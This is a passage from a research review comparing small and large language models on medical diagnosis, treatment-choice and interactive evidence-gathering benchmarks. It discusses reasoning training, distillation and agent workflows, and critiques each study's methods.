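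Each model wrote its own diagnosis ten times for each case, and another model judged whether each attempt matched the correct diagnosis. The score for ten attempts is the share of cases in which at least one was correct, which is roughly like giving the clinician a list of up to ten possibilities. The team also tested the models on 302 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) had published. The table gives the percentages correct.

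| Model | Parameters | Case reports, 1 attempt | Case reports, 10 attempts | NEJM, 1 attempt | NEJM, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7B | 17.4 | 28.7 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| m1 7B | 7B | 15.5 | 29.1 | 9.9 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 16.1 | 33.2 | 7.0 | 21.2 |
| MedReason 8B | 8B | 24.8 | 38.2 | 16.9 | 29.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 32B | 27.2 | 39.8 | 18.2 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 32.0 | 48.0 | 27.2 | 43.7 |
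| o3 | not published | 47.0 | 64.5 | 43.0 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on clinicians' reasons | 8B | 27.8 | 47.9 | 16.9 | 30.8 |
| MedReason 8B, trained on clinicians' reasons | 8B | 30.3 | 50.1 | 17.9 | 34.8 |

The results for m1 7B suggest that a higher exam score may not mean better performance on patient cases. It beat Qwen2.5 7B, the model it was built from, by 11 points on MedQA-USMLE. It did no better than Qwen2.5 7B on the 897 case reports, although it did somewhat better on the NEJM cases.

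Training on the clinicians' reasons helped the small models much more. The reasons were short lists of points, and each model rewrote them as continuous text for its own training, so that no larger model could add facts. The training raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-attempt accuracy from 16.1% to 27.8%. It also raised the accuracy over ten attempts of MedReason 8B, a version of Llama that already had some medical reasoning training, from 38.2% to 50.1%, slightly above R1's 48.0%.

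This crossover is fragile, because the intervals around the two scores overlap and R1 is still ahead on the first attempt. On the NEJM cases, R1 leads by nine points whether the models have one attempt or ten. The 8B model therefore caught up only on cases like those it had trained on, and it stayed well behind o3 on both tests. However, some of the larger models' lead may come from memory, because the reports were publicly available, some for many years.

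Wu and colleagues also measured how many of the clinicians' reasons appeared in each model's reasoning. R1 covered 64.2%, and MedReason 8B covered 40.7% before the new training and 52.2% after. The models typically left out a competing diagnosis or the finding that ruled it out. In one case, m1 7B diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection. The clinicians had ruled it out because the patient's rash was salmon-colored and got worse when the fever rose, which pointed to adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory condition.

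Small models trail by more points when they have no list of answers to choose from. On the radiology cases, Qwen 3.5 9B was 15.5 points behind the best model. On the case reports, MedReason 8B was 22.2 points behind o3 on the first attempt before its new training, and on the NEJM cases it was 26.1 points behind. The gap in odds doesn't clearly grow. The best model's odds of being right were 3.5 times the small model's on the radiology cases, 2.7 times on the case reports and 3.7 times on the NEJM cases. Nananukul and Kejriwal found the same pattern when they removed the options from exam questions. The comparison here is rougher because the tests used different models and cases.

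### Exam scores as a guide to cases

A small model can score well on medical exams and poorly on full patient cases. DiagnosisArena is a test of 915 cases from published reports in which the model must name the diagnosis. In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) used it to test models made by their employer, John Snow Labs. The company's 7B medical model scored 89.4% on MedQA but 24.0% on DiagnosisArena. Its 32B medical reasoning model averaged 85.0% on standard medical tests but scored 22.2% on DiagnosisArena.

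Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 50.4% of the cases right, more than twice as many as the 7B model. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 40.1% and its general model 36.0%. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model, scored 18.9%, so neither size alone nor a high exam score is enough to do well on full cases. John Snow Labs' 78B model scored 14.2%, the lowest in its family. Bayeshi and colleagues suggest that larger models may dilute specialist knowledge, but the company's models differ in training as well as size, so the result doesn't show that extra parameters hurt performance.

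Small models can also fall far behind on the exam itself. *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests "complex medical diagnostics" with 1,000 MedQA exam questions. The researchers ran an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with its parameters compressed to four bits, on a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory. It answered 55.0% correctly, compared with 89.5% for the full R1 and 78.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning level.

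That result reflects this particular model more than 8B models in general. Ren and colleagues measured 78.1% accuracy for Qwen3 8B and 76.9% for BioMed-R1 8B on a version of MedQA with five answer choices. Searching 18 medical textbooks raised the distilled model's accuracy by less than two points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered R1's by about four. The local model was more reliable, failing on the first request only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for R1 over the internet.

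Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, tested 77 models on harder exam questions. Many of the questions come from a collection limited to those that fewer than half of an earlier set of systems answered correctly. The models had to write out the full text of an answer choice. The table shows the percentage correct for some of the models on three of the question sets. MetaMedQA adds choices such as "I don't know" and some questions that have no valid answer.

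| Model | Type | MedBullets | MedQA | MetaMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 17.2 | 23.0 | 18.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | medical reasoning | 19.5 | 29.3 | 24.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | general | 13.9 | 15.3 | 12.3 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning 14B | reasoning | 28.8 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general | 13.5 | 16.3 | 11.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | medical reasoning | 30.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | reasoning | 44.9 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
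| o3 | reasoning | 70.8 | 78.0 | 64.0 |

Some models score below random guessing because the selection favors questions with tempting wrong answers. Phi-4 Reasoning beats Llama 3.3 70B on all three sets, which supports the view that reasoning can replace size. But the larger reasoning models beat Phi-4 Reasoning, with o3 ahead by up to 45 points.

### A workflow around a 7B model

Bayeshi and colleagues raised their 7B model's score on DiagnosisArena from 24.0% to 60.1% without changing its parameters. They built a program around it, the DeepLens Diagnosis Agent, that divides each case into five stages:

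1. The model extracts the findings, test results and timeline into a fixed table, and every later stage relies on the table for facts about the patient.
2. The program searches more than 200 million scholarly records for relevant articles, and retrieves short hints about which diagnoses certain combinations of findings suggest.
3. The model proposes about four diagnoses and scores each from 1 to 10.
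4. After a second search, the model lists the evidence for and against each diagnosis, quoting the table. The program deletes any point whose quotation doesn't match the table exactly.
5. The model picks one of the proposed diagnoses and gives its confidence.

Each case takes about 24,000 tokens and 24 seconds. The score is almost ten points above Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and the estimated cost per case is lower ($0.0072 against $0.0110).

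Some of these stages are clearly reasoning. A reasoning model may list candidates and check each against the findings in its chain of thought, and the workflow makes a small model do so every time. Searching the literature is different because it can supply facts the model may not have stored. Bayeshi and colleagues credit the whole 36-point gain to workflow design, but they didn't test the workflow without its searches. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other large models doesn't isolate the workflow's effect either, because those models answered from a single prompt without search.

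The searches may even have found the answers. The team does not say whether it removed the articles that the test cases came from. The hints raise a similar concern. Bayeshi and colleagues describe them as general, but some of their examples name specific diseases, and they don't say which cases the hints came from.

They also ran the workflow on ten cases that GPT-5.2 had got wrong and ten that it had got right. The workflow solved eight of the cases GPT-5.2 had got wrong and all ten of the others. It solves only 60% of DiagnosisArena overall, so these 20 cases were evidently easier for it than most and are weak evidence of how it compares with GPT-5.2.

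*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, an academic study, gives a better idea of how much the steps add beyond search. It tested 25 models with 0.5B to 670B parameters on radiology questions. The models averaged 67% with no search, 69% with a single search, and 75% when they searched and summarized the evidence in several rounds. Most of the gain therefore came from working in steps, although each round also brought in more evidence. Small and mid-sized models gained the most and the largest hardly changed, so this kind of workflow can narrow the gap between sizes. The average gain of eight points is far smaller than the one John Snow Labs reported.

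### Rare diseases

Small models are least likely to have stored the facts about rare diseases, so one would expect size to matter most there. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* reports how well six general models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4, recalled the typical signs and causal genes of 10,892 rare diseases. The models generally recalled few of the facts in expert-maintained references. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 did best on genes, with more than 60%, but were much less precise about signs.

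Much of this weakness does not show up on multiple-choice questions. Ren and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.5% and BioMed-R1 8B scored 83.5% on ReDis-QA, a multiple-choice test about rare diseases.

Specialized training can help a model of moderate size. RaDaR is a 32B reasoning model for diagnosing rare diseases from a clinician's free-text notes. Its developers started with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on published and synthetic cases, according to FriendliAI's model-hosting page, *RaDaR 32B*. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports that RaDaR included the correct disease in its first five suggestions more often than any other open model tested. Its lead over the next best model was 1.07% for diseases that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000 and 6.90% for those that affect one in a million. The specialized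 training helped more with rarer diseases, which fits the view that small models mainly lack facts, though these results don't show how RaDaR compares with closed frontier models.

Larger models can gain from the same kind of help. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a version of DeepSeek-R1 given rare-disease knowledge, clinicians' reasoning and a tool for searching links between genes, symptoms and diseases. DeepRare adds more than 40 specialized tools to the general model DeepSeek-V3, according to the news report *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) reports that DeepRare's first suggestion was correct 57.2% of the time, 23.8 points above the next-best method. If a hospital can run only a 32B model, that model would therefore still be competing with large models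 that have had the same help.

Rarer conditions widen the gap only up to a point, because eventually every model fails. In the radiology test, at most 36% of the models solved each of the 23 hardest cases, which included rare tumor types, unusual infections and rare syndromes. On DiagnosisArena, none of 11 models solved 122 of the 915 cases, and most of those involved rare conditions. Li found the same pattern for general facts.

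### Treatment decisions

Choosing a treatment is harder for models than making a diagnosis, whatever their size. Munim and colleagues gave their models 130 eye-care questions, 39 on diagnosis and 91 on management. Each question had five to nine options, and the model had to select every correct one.

| Model | Diagnosis (%) | Management (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 82.1 | 64.8 |
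| Gemma 4 31B | 84.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.6 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.2 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3 | 73.6 |

GPT-OSS 20B scored five points below the 120B model on diagnosis, a gap of only two questions, and 14 points below it on management, a gap of 13 questions. The team reported each model's results at the reasoning level that scored best, so both models' scores are slightly inflated.

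Other models don't follow this pattern. Qwen 3.5 9B was ten points behind DeepSeek-R1 on diagnosis and nine behind on management, and Gemma 4 31B was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro on management than on diagnosis. These results are therefore weak evidence that treatment questions widen the gap between small and large models.

Models of all sizes do better when they are given a reference answer. In a third task, Munim and colleagues asked models to grade other models' diagnoses from 1 to 5 by comparing them with a reference answer. Qwen 3.5 9B's median difference from the experts' grades was zero, the same as GPT-5.1's. On treatment plans, the 9B model's grades were typically half a point too high, and GPT-5.1's were a third of a point too high.

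Large models also have trouble with treatment when experts grade their written answers. Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, gave four large models nine published kidney cases in stages. Four kidney specialists scored nine steps of the work without knowing which model had done it. The models did best at summarizing the patient and updating the diagnosis after test results, averaging 7.5 out of 8 on each. They did worst at listing the first possible diagnoses and planning treatment, averaging about 6.6 on each. When one patient suddenly developed a serious infection, the models did not change the treatment plan adequately. The three reasoning models all scored higher than Llama 4 Maverick, a large general model. The specialists often disagreed in their scores, and the study included no small model.

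MR-Bench provides the clearest evidence that a treatment task can widen the gap. Ren and colleagues built it from 1,000 admissions in a database of intensive care patients, taking 250 from each of four periods to cover changes in medical practice. In one task, the model is given the patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and part of the drug list, and must pick the missing drugs from eight options. Many of the wrong options are drugs known to interact with the right one. In the other task, the model must pick the procedures that the patient had.

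The table shows accuracy on the two tasks alongside each small model's average on eight standard test sets.

| Model | Exam average (%) | Missing drugs (%) | Procedures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.0 | 23.7 | 50.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | 51.6 | 21.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 | 21.3 | 59.5 |
| m1 7B | 59.8 | 20.6 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| BioMed-R1 8B | 61.3 | 24.2 | 55.2 |
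| Qwen3 8B | 66.0 | 26.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o | | 36.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 | | 54.4 | 73.8 |

Qwen3 8B was 27.5 points behind GPT-5 on drugs and 13.6 points behind on procedures. The gap is also larger in odds, with a ratio of 3.2 for drugs and 1.9 for procedures. Drug interactions are hard to work out from other knowledge, so one would expect a small model's limited storage to hurt it here. Reasoning and newer training also matter, because GPT-4o, an older general model, was only 9.4 points ahead of Qwen3 8B on drugs. One weakness of the answer key is that it records the drug the patient received, when another might have been just as reasonable.

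Medical training had mixed effects on how well models handled the real patients' records in MR-Bench. MedGemma 4B averaged 7.6 points higher than Gemma 3 4B on the exams but did worse on both MR-Bench tasks, by 18 points on procedures. m1 7B also gained on the exams and lost slightly on MR-Bench. BioMed-R1 8B improved on both the exams and MR-Bench, but the Llama model it came from had started well below Qwen2.5 7B.

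## Whether small reasoning models can gather the evidence themselves

Whoever writes up a patient case has already decided which findings matter. A clinician seeing a new patient starts with a complaint, such as a week of fever, and has to choose what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. Each finding changes what is worth asking next. A recent trip to West Africa makes malaria likely enough to test for, but the clinician may never hear about the trip without asking. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of medical outpatients in which the history alone was enough to diagnose most patients.

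A model that has to gather evidence itself can fail in ways that don't appear when it is given the full case at once. It may never request the decisive finding, or it may settle on a diagnosis too early, an error clinicians call premature closure. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models received 1,035 cases piece by piece. The models gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns, and laboratory results often prompted an answer even when the models had been told to wait. When models revised their answers, they went from wrong to right up to 10.6 times as often as from right to wrong, so waiting would often have helped.

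Reasoning training raises a small model's exam scores. The hospital also needs to know whether it helps the model decide what to ask.

### The same cases given whole and by request

Zhan and colleagues tested 15 models on two versions of the 468 cases in ROUNDS-Bench. In the full version, the model reads the whole record and names the diagnosis. In the interactive version, it starts with the patient's age, sex and chief complaint and has up to ten turns. In each turn it can request the history of the present illness, the past medical history, the physical examination or one named test. About half of the cases come from exam questions and the rest from hospital records and published case reports.

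The simulated patient is another language model, Qwen2.5 32B, which finds the requested part of the record and returns it word for word. If the record doesn't include a requested test, it replies that the test has not been performed. It gives no information in response to a request for everything. The evidence is the same in both versions, so a drop in accuracy reflects what the model being tested requested and how it handled facts that arrived in pieces.

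This is a fairly easy test of questioning. One request for the history of the present illness returns that whole section, so the model doesn't have to think to ask about details such as travel. It mainly has to choose tests and decide when to stop.

DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers, giving two points for the exact disease, one for the right type of disease and none for a wrong answer. Only two-point answers counted as accurate. Each model also had to list three findings supporting its diagnosis, and the evidence counted as complete only if all three supported the diagnosis and had come up in the conversation. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the 15 models, and Zhan and colleagues say that clinicians should still check its grades.

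| Model | Parameters | Type | Whole case (%) | By request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | reasoning | 65.2 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | general | 59.2 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | reasoning | 59.4 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14B | reasoning | 57.7 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8B | reasoning | 53.4 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32B | general | 49.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14B | general | 42.5 | 34.0 |
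| Qwen2.5 7B | 7B | general | 37.0 | 23.3 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 32B | distilled | 53.4 | 33.9 |
| R1-distilled 14B | 14B | distilled | 47.0 | 23.3 |

Every model did worse when it had to request the evidence, by 12.75 points on average. The share of answers with complete evidence fell about twice as much, by 24.36 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right disease in 49.4% of cases but had complete evidence in only 42.5%, so in at least 6.9% of cases its diagnosis was correct but lacked full support, and a clinician would have trouble checking it.

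Larger models did better within each family. Zhan and colleagues describe accuracy as rising roughly with the logarithm of size, which would mean that each doubling adds the same number of points, but the Qwen scores flatten faster than that. Going from 7B to 14B added 10.7 points for Qwen2.5, while going from 14B to 32B, slightly more than a doubling, added 5.1. Size also mattered a little more when the models had to ask for evidence. Qwen3 32B led the 8B version by 6.0 points when given whole cases and by 8.8 when it had to ask, and Qwen2.5 32B's lead over the 7B version grew from 12.4 to 15.8. With 468 cases, each score has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so these changes are only suggestive.

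The results also support the view that reasoning can make up for smaller size. Qwen3 8B matched Qwen2.5 32B when both had to request the evidence. Qwen3 32B solved ten more cases than DeepSeek-V3, which has about twenty times as many parameters, and only five fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Qwen3 is newer than Qwen2.5, so the results can't be credited to reasoning alone, and Google has released stronger models since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the accuracy also came from exam-style cases. When models had to request evidence, they averaged more than 50% on these cases and less than 35% on published case reports.

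### Asking a patient in plain conversation

Ravenda and colleagues built a harder test from 1,000 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts from a one-sentence referral and can ask the simulated patient anything, but the patient answers only the question asked, briefly and in everyday language. A separate program returns the original test results, including images. The model has 50 turns. The scores below count partly correct diagnoses as successes. For the last column, every model based its diagnoses on the conversations held by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best questioner.

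| Model | Parameters | Built-in reasoning | Whole case (%) | Own questions (%) | GLM's questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | not published | yes | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 321B | yes | 79.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 763B | yes | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | not published | yes | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | no | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
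| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | no | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 8B | no | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |

The models lost 25 to 37 points, two to three times the average loss in ROUNDS-Bench. Thinking of the right question may be harder than choosing a section of the record, which would explain the larger loss, but the cases and scoring also differ.

Ministral 8B scored 23.6 points below GLM when both were given whole cases and 32.5 points below when both had to ask their own questions. The odds ratio between them also rose, from 3.1 to 4.3. In contrast, when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from exam questions, the gap between small and large models grew in points but not in odds. Having to ask questions therefore seems to put the small model at an additional disadvantage.

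Parameter count explains little of this. Llama 4 Scout, with 109B parameters, questioned patients about as badly as the 8B model, and GLM beat a DeepSeek model more than twice its size. The four models with built-in reasoning took the top four places. But they also come from newer generations than the other three, and no small reasoning model was tested, so we can't tell from these results whether reasoning training would have made an 8B model question patients well.

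With GLM's conversations, Ministral 8B rose from 21.9% to 45.9%, within nine points of GLM. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that weaker models fail mainly at gathering evidence. That conclusion is probably somewhat overstated, because the conversations included GLM's written readings of the images, and its questions show which diseases it suspected. Still, the small model did far better when a stronger model had asked the questions, and in a hospital a clinician could ask them.

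Asking more questions was not enough. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all 50 turns, but their scores differed by almost 22 points. Even GLM missed a lot of information, since the models scored 9.9 to 27.6 points lower when given its conversations than when given the whole case.

### Size and questioning in two specialist tests

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. A hematologist wrote the cases for the study, so no model could have seen them in training. The models requested one piece of information at a time over three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the final treatment plan. The overall score is the average of the marks for the diagnosis, the list of alternative diagnoses and the treatment.

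Among the models of known size, parameter count correlated at 0.45 with this score, which accounts for about 20% of the variation. The share of the available information that a model requested correlated at 0.69 with the score across all 32 models, which accounts for about 48%. GPT-OSS 20B scored 50.0%, ahead of Qwen3 235B (45.6%) and Llama 3.3 70B (40.2%). The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%.

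The comparison between GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B comes closest to isolating the effect of size. The 120B model scored 56.4%, 6.4 points more than the 20B model, and its lead on exam questions was similar, at 6.1 points. A judge model found errors in 25% of the 20B model's reasoning texts and 6.7% of the 120B model's. Typical errors were stopping the search after one plausible explanation and holding on to a first impression.

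All the models requested too little information in the last round, when the genetic results that guide treatment became available. They obtained 26% of the available information in that round, compared with about 57% in each of the first two.

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether a model had done a proper assessment. Clinicians wrote 333 cases and specified the questions and tests each required. Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, named the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but met every requirement in only 29.4%.

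Nananukul and Kejriwal found no difference between DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro on their full set of exam questions. The two models were also level in KlinikeBench, at about 64%, when one prompt contained all the intake information. When they had to talk to the patient and use the clinical tools, V4 Pro fell to 29.4% and V4 Flash to 18.0%. Bad questions are probably not the main reason for the drop, because both models asked about more than 80% of the required topics. They may have had trouble with the tools for ordering tests and recording a diagnosis, but the drop would matter just as much to a hospital that wants a model to run a consultation from start to finish.

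### Why models distilled from R1 ask badly

In ROUNDS-Bench, the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost the most when they had to ask for evidence. Given the whole case, these distilled models beat plain Qwen2.5 models of the same size by more than four points at both 14B and 32B. When they had to ask, the 32B model fell five points behind its plain counterpart and the 14B model almost eleven. The distilled 14B model gathered complete evidence in only 16.2% of cases, against 39.5% for Qwen2.5 14B.

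Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the R1 solutions that the distilled models learned to copy. Those solutions start from a complete problem, so they show how to draw conclusions from given facts but not how to decide which fact to ask for next.

A lack of reinforcement learning could also explain part of the difference. Zhan and colleagues describe the distilled models as products of reinforcement learning, like Qwen3, but according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained them by imitation only. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), a 32B model distilled from R1 was consistently worse at recalling stored facts than a 32B reasoning model, and sometimes worse than the plain model. The distilled model sometimes wrote "Wait" and appeared to reconsider, yet kept its first guess. A model with this habit would be prone to premature closure.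 The distilled models may also follow ROUNDS-Bench's strict request format less reliably, which would waste some of their ten turns.

The best test of Zhan and colleagues' explanation is to keep distillation and change the training text. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with an 8B medical model built on Qwen3. Two larger models, Baichuan-M3 and GPT-5.4 mini, worked through 2,896 published cases by ordering tests and updating a list of possible diagnoses after each result. The team removed turns in which the leading diagnosis had moved away from the right answer or the tests had no bearing on how the list changed, then trained the 8B model on the remaining 32,681 examples. The table gives diagnostic accuracy, in percent, on an existing benchmark and on 300 rare-disease cases that the team selected.

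| Model | Parameters | MedR-Bench | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B medical model, before training | 8B | 51 | 46 |
| 8B medical model, after training | 8B | 74 | 69 |
| MedGemma 27B | 27B | 65 | 63 |
| QwQ 32B | 32B | 66 | 58 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 235B | 69 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | not published | 81 | 82 |

The training added 23 points on both benchmarks and raised the 8B model's scores above those of one of its teachers. On MedR-Bench, the share of appropriate tests that it ordered rose from 36% to 58%. This strongly suggests that distillation can teach a small model to gather evidence if the teacher's text shows evidence being gathered. GPT-5.4 was still 7 points ahead on MedR-Bench and 13 on the rare diseases, where stored knowledge probably matters more. The task was also easier than a real consultation, because the model began with the history and physical examination and only had to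 order tests.

### Judging a case before all the facts are in

To choose a good question, a model needs a reasonable idea of what might be wrong before it has most of the facts. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this skill separately. It divided US licensing exam cases into steps that follow the order of a medical record: present illness, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging. Physicians wrote or revised a list of suspected disorders for each step, which produced 3,078 problems, 305 of them for testing. At each step the model sees the findings so far and the physicians' lists from earlier steps, and must name the disorders it now suspects. It doesn't choose the next finding.

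The score is F1, which combines precision P, the share of the model's suspicions that match the physicians', with recall R, the share of the physicians' suspicions that the model names:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model | Parameters | First step | All steps | All steps, reason written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7B | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on ASCENT | 7B | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
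| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 7B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8B | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on ASCENT | 32B | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | not published | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| o3-mini | not published | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

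Small reasoning models did well against general ones here. Qwen3 8B scored higher than Qwen2.5 32B and about the same as GPT-5.2. Qwen3 32B did no better than the 8B version because it more often gave answers that were too broad. The intervals are about 0.05 either way. The larger reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, had their clearest lead at the first step, when the least information is available. At that step o3-mini scored 0.66 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.29, so the small model is weakest when a clinician would be choosing the first questions.

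Training on ASCENT raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by 0.10 and the 32B model's by 0.11 when they named only their suspicions. The gains were 0.06 and 0.05 when they wrote a reason first. Almost all of the gain was in precision, so the models made fewer unjustified guesses. Choi and colleagues also trained both models on HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning about the same exam questions, which works from the complete case. That raised the 7B model's score for suspicions alone by 0.03 and did not raise the 32B model's. As in *MedAction*, it mattered whether the training text showed a case unfolding.

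When each model had to build on its own earlier suspicions instead of the physicians', o3-mini's score fell from 0.72 to 0.10 and the trained 32B model's from 0.54 to 0.01. Choi and colleagues attribute the drops to errors carried over from step to step. That can't fully explain them, because o3-mini's score also fell at the first step, from 0.66 to 0.14, when it had no earlier suspicions to build on. Some other difference between the two set-ups must have lowered the scores, so the drops are weak evidence of how models would do in practice.

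The largest models have trouble with early judgment too. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, a study in *JAMA Network Open*, took 21 frontier models through 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The questions followed the order of a consultation, from the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings) to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. Medical students marked the answers. The main score rewards models that do evenly well, because it averages the products of neighboring scores for the five types of question:

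Score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Reasoning models had an average score of 0.76, and the others averaged 0.67. A model with the same accuracy on every type of question would need 87% accuracy to score 0.76 and 82% to score 0.67, so the gap corresponds to about five percentage points of accuracy. Reasoning alone may not explain this gap, because the reasoning group contains most of the newer models and Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off.

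Models usually got the final diagnosis right, but their failure rate on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. This figure makes the models look worse than they are, because an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no wrong one. For example, a model that judges each of eight options correctly 82% of the time, with independent errors, will fail the question about 80% of the time.

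Braitsch and colleagues gave partial credit and found the same weakness. All 32 models they tested scored lowest on the list of alternative diagnoses, averaging 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the main diagnosis. GPT-OSS 20B scored 33.6% on the alternatives, the 120B model 40.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 55.2%. The larger reasoning models did better, but none of the models tested did well. A hospital that let any of them decide when to stop asking questions would risk missing a diagnosis that the model had left off its list.
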